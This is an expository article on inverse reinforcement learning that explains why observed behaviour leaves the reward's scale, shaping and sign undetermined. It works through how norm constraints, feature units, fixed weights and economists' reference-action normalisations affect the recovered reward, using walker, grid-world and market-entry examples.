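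A person who never makes mistakes would prefer the better stretch every time, whether it was better by 1 unit or by 100. The observer therefore learns the order of the returns but not their sizes. This always leaves the positive scale of the reward undetermined, and in some environments it leaves much more undetermined. The additional ambiguity can affect which policy is best. Suppose three runs are ranked bad, middling and good, and the bad run returns 0 and the good run 10. The ranking is the same whether the middling run returns 6 or 4, but an agent choosing between that run and a coin toss between the other two should take the middling run if it returns 6 and the coin toss if it returns 4.

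The result depends on mistakes becoming rarer at exactly the rate the formula specifies as the margin grows, so it does not show that unreliable people are better sources of data. If someone presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time regardless of the options, the observer will see 90 per cent agreement for every pair and learn nothing about the margins. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the form of the noise and on unlimited data.

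### Recovering the reward from a softmax policy

An explicit formula shows what softmax behaviour leaves undetermined. It uses a slightly different model, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for choosing unpredictably. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets an algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, so that no demonstration is impossible under the model. At each step the agent receives

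f(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)

where f is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and λ = 1/c sets the strength of the bonus. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over action values that take account of the agent's own future randomness. Brown and Niekum's model assumes optimal behaviour after the current action. Skalse and colleagues find that the two models leave the same ambiguity.

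Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, including the bonus. The optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( [f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f in terms of π and V. The observer can estimate π from the agent's choices but has no direct information about V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v can take its place:

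f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. For every choice of v, this reward produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function. To prove the second claim, they consider the gap between v and the true value function of f. At the state where the gap is largest, it can be at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same reasoning at the state where it is smallest shows that it can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere.

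The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, which matches the one value of v for each state. In the corridor, softmax behaviour reduces the six unknown dimensions to three.

Suppose an agent turns left at a junction 88 per cent of the time and λ = 1. The formula gives

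f(left) − f(right) = 2 − γ[v(where left leads) − v(where right leads)]

If γ = 1/2 and the place on the left is worth 4 more, both turns have the same immediate reward, and the agent favours left only because of later rewards. If the two places are worth the same, the immediate reward for turning left is 2 higher. The agent turns left 88 per cent of the time in both cases, so this frequency isn't enough to tell them apart. We can tell them apart by watching the same agent with another discount factor or in sufficiently different surroundings.

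Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ. If the observer does not, behaviour determines only f/λ, again up to the choice of v, as dividing the formula by λ shows. The logarithm also makes the estimates sensitive to rare actions. An action that the agent takes once in 1,000 visits and one that it takes once in 10,000 differ in value by 2.3λ, so a few mistakes can determine much of the estimated size of the reward.

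### A method that fixes both the norm and the noise

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* applies the comparison model to video games. A neural network turns each screen into 64 features, and the algorithm samples weights on those features from a posterior based on ranked demonstrations. It sets ‖w‖₂ = 1 and β = 1.

The norm of the weights is fixed so that policies can be compared under all the sampled rewards. If one sample had weights a thousand times larger than the rest, it would represent the same preferences as its rescaled version but dominate any average of predicted returns. Putting every sample on the unit sphere gives them comparable influence on the average.

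Fixing β as well puts a limit on how reliable the rankings can appear. If the feature totals of two runs are a distance d apart, no weights on the sphere can give the preferred run a probability above 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 73 per cent for d = 1. Totals over a long game may differ by far more than 1, and then the limit hardly matters. But d depends on how the network scales its features, which has nothing to do with the person ranking the games. In small grid tests, the same researchers used β = 50 and drew the true weights from the L1 ball.

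They justify their prior on the lowest-ranked demonstration by claiming that the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations, meaning rescaling and adding a constant. With β fixed, however, rescaling changes the likelihood. Doubling the weights, for example, turns a 73 per cent preference into an 88 per cent one. The error has little effect on their method because the norm is fixed anyway, but someone who relied on the claim to remove the norm constraint would get different results.

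In the game Beam Rider, the predicted returns ranked four partly trained policies correctly. The researchers then tried a policy that did nothing and survived for 99,994 steps. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy, although its true score was zero. They had suspected that a small positive reward at every step would make long runs look good, and fixing the size of the weights does not prevent this. The problem showed up in the spread of the samples, where the idle policy's fifth-percentile return was −1,557.

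The same check worked less well in Breakout. The idle policy's fifth percentile was 1.0, higher than the weakest trained policy's 0.5, even though that trained policy had scored some points. After the researchers added two more ranked games, one of them from the idle policy, the idle policy's fifth percentile fell to −13.5.

### Values and irrationality

So far we have assumed that c is positive, so that better actions are more likely. But for a single choice such as the walker's, reversing the signs of both c and w changes nothing, because (−c)(−w) = cw. A walker who likes parks, dislikes shops and tends to choose well behaves exactly like one with the opposite tastes who tends to choose badly. Fixing the norm of w doesn't distinguish the two, because w and −w have the same norm.

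Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, develop this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R), and many planner-reward pairs produce the same policy. If −p is the planner that responds to each reward as p would to its negative, then −p applied to −R gives p(R). A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore act the same way in every situation.

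Any reward fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because this holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a machine that tries to serve the person. They show that whatever the machine does, there is a reward consistent with the behaviour under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

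The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that just follows the observed policy
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
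- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and each of these pairs adds only a few lines to a program that generates it. Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its negative.

Requiring ‖R‖₁ = 1 excludes the zero reward, but this barely helps, because a planner that ignores its input fits the observed behaviour equally well with any reward that has unit norm. The other two rewards only need rescaling to meet the constraint.

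They also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible account of those people has to include the fact that this is a bias, how strong it is for chocolate and for wine, and which other influences on their spending reflect what they want. People from different cultures disagree about such questions, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

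This last part is a conjecture, and I think the weakest step is easy to locate.

A sensible account of a person is complex, but so is any program that reproduces everything the person does. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest such program might represent those goals and imperfections. The absurd pairs, which build on that program, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The conjecture's reasoning would also count against using simplicity to choose physical laws, because "these events happen" is an equally absurd law that fits all the data, yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success.

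*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that returns to the paper's argument, points out a limit to the comparison with physics. Two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but a machine that acts on R and one that acts on −R will do opposite things even if both predict the person perfectly. The reversed pair also doesn't depend on the conjecture, so doubts about complexity don't affect that part of the argument.

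A better reply is to assume something about the planner. Few would dispute that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, and assuming this rules out the reversed walker. Every method described so far assumes at least this much. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are needed, and call them normative because observation alone can't supply them. They add that since people often agree about what others want, they must already share some of these assumptions. But an assumption weak enough to be uncontroversial leaves most biases undetermined, and a stronger one, such as softmax choice with a known c, may be false.

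Evidence other than behaviour might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Each reward is the negative of the other, and calling is rational in both cases given her estimate. We could tell the two rewards apart if we could read Alice's decision procedure and knew what each part of it represented, because we could then see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner.

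### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In practice, an analyst picks a model of the agent's behaviour and hopes it is close enough. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how the observed policy can differ from the optimal, softmax and entropy-maximising models without leading the analyst to faulty conclusions about the reward.

Cao and colleagues' formula shows why some errors matter more than others. If the analyst assumes the wrong λ, the recovered reward is the true one multiplied by a positive number, plus shaping. The optimal policies are unaffected, so this mistake is harmless unless someone needs the scale. If the analyst instead assumes a discount factor γ̂ when the true one is γ, and happens to choose the correct value function V for v, the recovered reward is

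f(s, a) + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)]

The extra term is generally not a shaping term. With γ = 0.9 and γ̂ = 0.5, it rewards the agent with 0.4V(s′) for reaching a promising state, in addition to the rewards the agent later collects from there. A learner that uses this reward with the true discount factor may therefore behave differently from the person.

Assuming the wrong form of noise can greatly distort the estimated margins even when behaviour hardly changes. Suppose that one action is better than another by 10 units and λ = 1. A softmax agent would take the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. If the agent also slips at random and takes it 1 per cent of the time, an analyst who still assumes a softmax agent infers a gap of ln(99) ≈ 4.6, less than half the true one. This is one way the very mild errors that Skalse and Abate warn about can have large effects.

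They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theory. Freedman and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic. For example, if route A is closed for repairs and the observer doesn't know, the walker will mostly take C and will seem to dislike parks.

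Systematic biases are harder to handle than random slips, because more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. One well-documented bias is in how people discount the future. Standard models give a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ, but behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

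An analyst who assumes exponential discounting sees someone repeatedly pay for gym memberships they don't use, and may conclude that the person enjoys owning them. Using the right discount function would avoid this mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right function, unlimited observation of an agent that discounts non-exponentially usually leaves too much ambiguity to identify the correct optimal policy. Fixing the size of the reward doesn't help, because doubling all the rewards in the gym example doubles both totals and the person still goes home.

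## How the choice of norm and of feature units changes the recovered weights

When an agent's behaviour fits several rewards, the norm used to fix their size can also affect which one an algorithm returns. The feature units have a similar effect that can be larger.

### An L1 bound against an L2 bound

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two norms on a grid of 36 cells. The agent can move in four directions. A move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have none. The expert may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. As in Cao and colleagues' model, the expert receives a bonus of known strength for acting unpredictably, so its behaviour carries information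 about the scale of the reward.

The learner had one weight for each cell. In one version the weights had to lie in the unit L1 ball, and in the other in an L2 ball of radius 1/√2. The true weights have an L1 norm of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and an L2 norm of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1/√2, so they lie on the boundary of both balls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested each bound with a learner that was given the time limits and one that was not. They supplied 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 steps each, and repeated every test with 10 independent sets of demonstrations.

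The policy error was the total difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. With more demonstrations, it fell towards zero for the learner that knew the limits, but it was quite large for the one that did not. The reward error was the distance from the recovered reward to the true one, ignoring any added constant. It was much smaller under the L1 bound for both learners.

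Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that the L1 bound helped because it favours sparse weights, meaning weights that are mostly zero. After each update, their algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point in the ball. For the L1 ball, this subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every weight and stops at zero. For the L2 ball, it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so small weights shrink but never disappear. Here are two made-up examples with four weights, where each ball just reaches the true weights:

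| True weights | Estimate before the move | Nearest point in the L1 ball | Nearest point in the L2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0) | (0.53, 0.46, 0.07, −0.07) |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.35, 0.29, 0.17, 0.12) |

In the first row, the L1 result is closer to the truth (a distance of 0.07 compared with 0.10). In the second, where the agent cares equally about everything, the L1 result is further away (0.32 compared with 0.19). An L1 bound would therefore be a poor choice for a driver who minds many small discomforts, because it would tend to drop some of them and exaggerate others.

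The size of the ball probably helped as well. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the analyst can still add a constant to every cell and, where a time limit is binding, raise the reward in the restricted area, since the limit already stops the expert from spending more time there. But the true weights already have the largest L1 norm the ball allows. Subtracting a small amount d from all 36 weights lowers the norm by 2d on the two rewarded cells and raises it by d on each of the other 34, and extra reward in a restricted area raises it further. As long as the restricted areas leave at least three unrewarded cells free, no combination of these changes stays inside the L1 ball. In the L2 ball, subtracting 1/36 from every weight reduces the squared norm from 0.50 to 0.47, which leaves room for an imaginary reward in the restricted areas.

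A larger L1 ball would have included the other rewards as well, and a smaller one would have excluded the true reward, but an analyst rarely knows the true reward's size in advance. The experiment is good evidence for an L1 bound when the reward is sparse and its size is roughly known, but it doesn't test rewards that aren't sparse or whose size is unknown.

Whether a reward is sparse also depends on which features the analyst chooses. A walker with weights (1/2, 1/2) on the counts of parks and shops cares about both features. If the analyst instead records the sum and difference of the two counts, the same reward has weights (1/2, 0), so only the sum has a nonzero weight.

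### When the features identify the reward

In another test on the same grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put no bound on the weights and gave the learner the expert's exact behaviour. They compared the full list of 36 features with a shorter list covering only the 20 cells around the edge, where the rewarded cells are. The error in this table is the total difference between the learner's and the expert's discounted visits to each state and action, which can be at most 2. The last column gives this error after the time limits are removed.

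| Features | Learner knows the limits | Error with limits | Error without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edge cells | Yes | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 |
| All 36 cells | Yes | Below 0.00001 | 0.021 |
| 20 edge cells | No | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

The learner with 20 features recovered the reward almost perfectly. The learner with 36 features matched the expert when the limits applied but did slightly worse without them, because it could not infer how rewarding the restricted areas were. A learner that isn't given the limits has to reproduce their effect with penalties. It can do this fairly well with a feature for every cell, but the penalties remain when the limits are removed.

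Their Proposition 4.14 gives a condition under which the features identify the reward exactly. It uses three matrices, each with one row for every state and action:

- Φ has one column per feature.
- E − γP has columns that generate every possible shaping term. (E matches each state-action pair to its state, and P contains the transition probabilities.)
- Ψ has one column per limit, with a one wherever that limit applies.

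The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. The condition is

rank[Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank[E − γP, Ψ]

This means that no reward built from the features, other than zero, can also be built from shaping terms and the columns of Ψ. Suppose two rewards built from the features fit the same behaviour. Under the proposition's assumptions, which the expert's bonus for unpredictability satisfies, they can differ only by shaping terms and multiples of the columns of Ψ. Their difference is also built from the features, so it must be zero, and the two rewards are the same.

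The three-room corridor has no limits, so only shaping matters. A shaping term that depends on the room alone must be a constant. With one feature for each room, Φ and E − γP each have rank 3, but their column spaces share the constant reward, so their combined rank is 5 rather than 6 and the condition fails. If the analyst drops the feature for room 2, Φ has rank 2, the combined rank is still 5, and the condition holds. A noisy agent's behaviour then identifies the reward, including its scale if the analyst knows the strength of the bonus.

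Whether the condition holds doesn't depend on a norm or on the true weights. Adding a norm to the full list of features is not a reliable substitute, since rewards that differ by a constant, such as (0, ½, 1) and (−1, −½, 0), can have the same norm. The analyst identifies the reward by assuming that some cells or rooms have no reward of their own. If that assumption is false, the analyst may still get a unique answer, but it can be wrong.

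### Weights depend on units

A weight is an amount of reward per unit of a feature, so changing the unit changes the weight. Suppose a walker has weights (1/2, 1/2) on stretches of park and shops. If the analyst records shops in half-stretches, the shop count for every route doubles and the shop weight halves, which gives (1/2, 1/4). Rescaling to an L1 norm of one gives (2/3, 1/3). The walker now appears to care twice as much about parks as about shops, although the value of every route has changed by the same factor.

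The analyst can give any nonzero weight as large or as small a share as they like in this way. Only the signs of the weights, and which of them are zero, don't depend on the units. (The rank condition is also unaffected, because multiplying a column by a positive number does not change any rank.)

Units can affect the inference itself. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm depends on the features being scaled correctly. When that algorithm compared route A with route B, the gap in features was (2, −1) and the weights pointed in the same direction, so a stretch of shops was half as bad as a stretch of park was good. Measuring shops in half-stretches changes the gap to (2, −2). A half-stretch of shops is then as bad as a stretch of park is good, so a whole stretch is twice as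 bad, which makes the inferred dislike of shops four times as strong as before.

Neu and Szepesvári's method adjusts the weights to bring the learner's action probabilities closer to the expert's. Ordinary gradient descent would depend on the units, because doubling a feature's counts doubles the gradient for its weight but halves the change that weight needs. They use natural gradients instead, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. With very small steps, the learner then passes through the same sequence of policies in any units. In two artificial domains, they found the method more reliable and efficient than some earlier ones. The weights it returns still depend on the analyst's choice of units, though, and so do the shares obtained by normalising them.

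We can compare features without this problem by multiplying each weight by the range of its feature. Parks vary from 0 to 3 across the walker's routes and shops from 0 to 2, so weights of (1/2, 1/2) give effects of 1.5 and 1. If shops are recorded in half-stretches, their weight falls to 1/4 and their range rises to 4, so their effect is still 1. But these effects depend on the routes as well as on the walker. If the town opened a route with 10 stretches of shops, the effect of shops would rise to 5 even if the walker's tastes stayed the same.

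### Uniform priors under different norms and units

The implications of a uniform prior on a sphere depend on both the norm and the units. Suppose the walker chooses route A and never makes mistakes. How likely is it that a stretch of park matters more to the walker than a stretch of shops, whether the walker likes shops or not?

On the L1 sphere, the weights that explain the choice cover 17/12 of a side of the diamond. Parks outweigh shops along half of each of two sides, or one side in total, so the probability is 1 ÷ (17/12) = 12/17. On the L2 sphere, the weights that explain the choice span 135 degrees of the circle. Parks outweigh shops along 90 of those degrees, so the probability is 2/3. The last column gives the results of the same calculation with shops measured in half-stretches, but still comparing whole stretches.

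| Uniform prior on | Shops in whole stretches | Shops in half-stretches |
|---|---|---|
| L1 sphere | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| L2 sphere | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| L∞ sphere | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Under the L1 prior, changing the unit reduces the probability by 0.10, while switching from L1 to L2 in the original units reduces it by only 0.04. An analyst who justifies the choice of norm but not the choice of units may have overlooked the more important choice.

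The choice of norm also matters before the observer has seen any behaviour, because one feature is more likely to dominate under a uniform L1 prior than under a uniform L2 prior. With three features, the chance that one weight is larger in absolute value than the other two combined is 75 per cent under the L1 prior and about 65 per cent under the L2 prior.

### Correlated features and shares of importance

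Normalised weights that add up to one cannot be read as percentages of importance when features are correlated, even if the feature units are agreed.

Suppose that the analyst adds birdsong as a third feature, and that birds sing in every stretch of park and nowhere else. The routes become (3, 1, 3), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Only the sum of the weights on parks and birdsong affects any route's value, so the following weights all imply the same preferences:

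- (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- (1/4, 1/2, 1/4)
- (0, 1/2, 1/2)

The share for parks can be anything from zero to a half. The L1 norm is the same for all three, so it can't determine the share. The L2 norm is smallest for the even split, but this is a property of the norm and isn't evidence about whether the walker listens to the birds. If the weights can have opposite signs, the share for shops is also uncertain. The weights (1, 1/2, −1/2) also imply the same preferences, and rescaling them gives (1/2, 1/4, −1/4), which halves the share for shops.

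Features that are nearly the same cause a similar problem, because small errors in the data then have large effects on the weights. Without shops, route A might have features (3, 3) for parks and birdsong, and route B (1, 1.1). If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, the weights are (1, 0). If B is worth 1.05 instead, they are (1/2, 1/2). Under softmax choice with c = 1 and a third route worth nothing, that change in B's worth increases how often B is taken relative to the third route by about 5 per cent. A small error in the recorded frequencies can therefore move half of the weight from parks to birdsong.

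Irrelevant features can also take weight away from the relevant ones. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) describes a test on simulated walking. (Inverse optimal control is control engineers' name for much the same problem as IRL, usually with costs instead of rewards.) Under ideal conditions, the mean error in the recovered weights was below 1 per cent. Adding irrelevant features harmed the weights more than any other condition tested, but those features received substantial weight under only one of the true weightings.

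A shorter list of features would reduce these problems but might leave out something the agent cares about. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) choose between candidate lists by adding a complexity penalty to a measure of how badly each list fits the demonstrations. They require non-negative weights with an L1 norm of one, and their penalty grows with the sum of the features' maximum values. Recording a feature in units half the size therefore doubles its contribution to the penalty, so the choice of units can influence which features the method keeps.

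### Fixing a single weight

Control engineers often require the weights to sum to one, which *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* (2023) describes as a typical way to avoid the all-zero solution. If the weights are also non-negative, they lie on the simplex that Syed and Schapire used. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that if the non-negative weights that fit the data form a cone of two or more dimensions, more than one point on the simplex fits the data. If negative weights are allowed, requiring them to sum to one can exclude real preferences. For example, the weights (1/2, −1/2) sum to zero, so no rescaling makes them sum to one.

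The value chosen for the sum of the weights matters if another part of the method has a fixed scale. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) presents a method that learns non-negative weights from plans and suggested corrections, with the sum of the weights set to N + 1, the number of stages in a plan. The training objective includes a margin m that each correction should achieve. Doubling the sum has the same effect on the ratios of the weights as halving m, so the two need to be chosen together.

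Another common method is to fix one weight at a known value. In *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020) set the first weight to a positive number and say that this loses no generality. They expect similar results if the norm is fixed instead.

Fixing one weight makes the others easier to calculate. Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space*, writes the conditions for optimal behaviour as linear equations in the unknown weights, with zero on one side, so the equations do not determine the scale of the weights. Once one weight is fixed, its terms become constants and move to the other side. Ordinary least squares then gives the remaining weights, provided the recorded behaviour is varied enough. Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement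 Learning*, take the same step and describe it as without loss of generality.

The claim is correct when the fixed weight is certain to be positive. Kamalapurkar fixes the penalty on the first control input, such as the force from a motor, and assumes that every input has a positive penalty. The weight of an arbitrary feature may not be positive.

Fixing a reward weight at 1 fails if its true value is zero, because no rescaling can turn zero into one. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) tests its method on a simulated agent whose true weights are 0 and 1 on two state variables and 1 on its control input. The paper fixes the weight on the control input, which works. Fixing the weight on the first state variable at 1 would have made the true preferences impossible to represent.

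Fixing a weight at a value with the wrong sign can reverse the recovered preferences without worsening the fit. If the true weights satisfy linear equations with zero on one side, so does any negative multiple of them. For example, if the true weights are (1, −1) and the analyst fixes the second at 1, the solution is (−1, 1), which fits the equations perfectly but reverses every preference.

Normalising by fixing one weight at 1 makes the other weights unstable if the fixed weight was close to zero. Suppose there are only two features, parks and shops, and that the weight on parks is 1 while estimates of the weight on shops range from 0.05 to 0.15. Rescaling so that the weight on shops is 1 gives a weight on parks anywhere between 6.7 and 20. Rescaling to an L1 norm of 1 gives a weight on parks between 0.87 and 0.95.

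The walker's choice of route A implies that the weight on parks is positive unless both weights are zero, so it is safe to fix that weight at 1. The weight on shops can then be anything from −3 to 2. Fixing the weight on shops at 1 would rule out every walker who dislikes them. With parks fixed at 1, the weight on shops is an exchange rate, which is easier to interpret than a share. A weight of −1 means that one stretch of park makes up for one stretch of shops. If shops are counted in half-stretches, the weight becomes −1/2 but describes the same trade.

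## Fixing a reference reward in each state, and using the reward in a new environment

Fixing one weight at 1 settles only the scale of a reward. Economists who infer preferences from repeated choices go further and fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. Unlike a unit norm, this removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, but the analyst must know something about the agent's reward in every state.

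In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the agent maximises its reward plus a random shock to each option, which the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent chooses with the same probabilities as one that receives a bonus for unpredictability. So in both economics and inverse reinforcement learning, shaping leaves one free number per state even if the analyst knows the size of the noise.

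### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Suppose a firm is either in a market or out of it. Each year it decides whether to be active. Being active puts it in the market next year, and being inactive puts it out. The firm pays 24 to enter, earns 3 for each further year it stays, and gets 20 for its equipment when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.9. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) study a model of this kind in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*.

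| State and choice | True reward | Shaped reward | True, at L1 norm 1 | Shaped, at L1 norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out, stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out, enters | −24 | −6 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| In, leaves | 20 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| In, stays | 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The shaped reward, with Φ = 20 in the market and Φ = 0 outside it, counts the equipment as an asset. Entering costs only 6, because the firm acquires equipment it can sell next year for 20, which is worth 18 now. Staying earns only 1, because waiting a year to sell costs the firm 2.

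Both rewards make the same policies optimal. They still differ after each is rescaled to an L1 norm of one, so rescaling does not single one out. Only the shaped reward gives inactivity a reward of zero in both states, so requiring this selects the shaped reward.

The same thing happens in any MDP. Suppose two rewards differ by shaping and both give the reference action its stated reward. The shaping term must then be zero for that action, so Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] in every state, where s′ is the state that follows the reference action. In the state where |Φ| is largest, this equation means |Φ| is at most γ times itself, so Φ is zero everywhere.

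Fixing a reference reward in each state doesn't set the scale of the reward. Economists usually set it by fixing the scale of the noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) does this by setting the temperature to 1, so the reward is measured in units of the noise.

### From bus engines to a general rule

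An early example is John Rust's 1987 model of a bus depot, in which a manager uses a bus's mileage to decide whether to replace its engine. As Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe it, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at any mileage, and that an engine with no mileage costs nothing to run. With X possible mileages, the first assumption gives X − 1 restrictions and the second gives one more, which matches the X numbers that behaviour leaves free.

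In other accounts, Rust fixes the payoff of replacement. The difference matters less than it might seem, because any restrictions just enough to determine the payoffs are equivalent to fixing the payoffs of some reference action in advance.

Magnac and Thesmar stated the general result in 2002. If one action in each state has a known reward of zero, the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine every other reward. Kang gives a proof that also shows how to compute them. Below, a₀ is the reference action, V(s) is the value of state s, including the bonus, and the noise is 1.

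1. Under softmax choice, the value of taking a₀ is V(s) + log π(a₀|s).
2. Since a₀ has no reward of its own, its value is also γE[V(s′)], where s′ follows a₀.
3. Equating the two gives V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s). This is one linear equation per state, and together they have exactly one solution.
4. Putting this V into the softmax formula for the reward gives r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where s′ now follows a.

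Suppose a noisier firm repeats its last choice 80 per cent of the time, whether it is in the market or out. With inactivity as the reference, V(out) = 0.9V(out) − ln 0.8, so V(out) = 2.23. Then V(in) = 0.9 × 2.23 − ln 0.2 = 3.62. Step 4 gives a reward of −2.63 for entering and 0.14 for staying in.

### Fixing an average instead of one action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the rule. The analyst picks a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward under μ to equal that number:

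Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

If μ always takes the same action, this is the economists' rule. If μ takes every action with equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The reference action can also differ between states.

The reward is again unique, by the same argument as before with an average over μ in place of the single action. The method for computing it has three steps:

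1. Estimate the choice probabilities π(a|s). This is an ordinary classification problem.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as if it were a reward, and compute the action values Q(s, a) of an agent that follows μ. This takes a series of regressions.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s, b) + g(s).

The method works because log π(a|s) is one of the rewards that explain the behaviour. Its exponentials sum to one over the actions in each state, so an agent with this reward has a value of zero everywhere and chooses actions with probabilities π. Steps 2 and 3 add a shaping term to this reward, with Φ(s) equal to the average of Q(s, a) under μ. The average of the formula in step 3 under μ is then g(s), as required.

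Two choices of μ, both with g = 0, give very different rewards for the noisy firm:

| State and choice | Inactivity set to zero | Average set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Out, stays out | 0 | 0.69 |
| Out, enters | −2.63 | −0.69 |
| In, leaves | 0 | −0.69 |
| In, stays | 0.14 | 0.69 |

In the first column, the firm faces a large entry cost and earns a small profit. In the second, it prefers to keep doing what it did before. The rewards in both columns reproduce the firm's choices exactly.

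The general form has a practical advantage when the agent rarely takes the reference action, because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. In the paper's experiments, the method stayed accurate as the number of actions grew, and it recovered rewards better than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single reference action.

Some questions can be answered without normalising the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using log π as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The shaping term cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's.

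### What the reference reward assumes

Kang calls the reference-action rule a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is correct for behaviour in one environment. Whatever the agent's choice probabilities are, some reward with a zero for the reference action fits them perfectly, so the agent's choices can never show that the zero is wrong.

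But the zero can easily be false as a claim about the agent. In the first firm's case, it would mean that leaving the market earns nothing, when it actually earns 20. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that setting the reference payoff to zero is common but can affect predictions. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a criterion much like that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a quantity is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for every equivalent reward.

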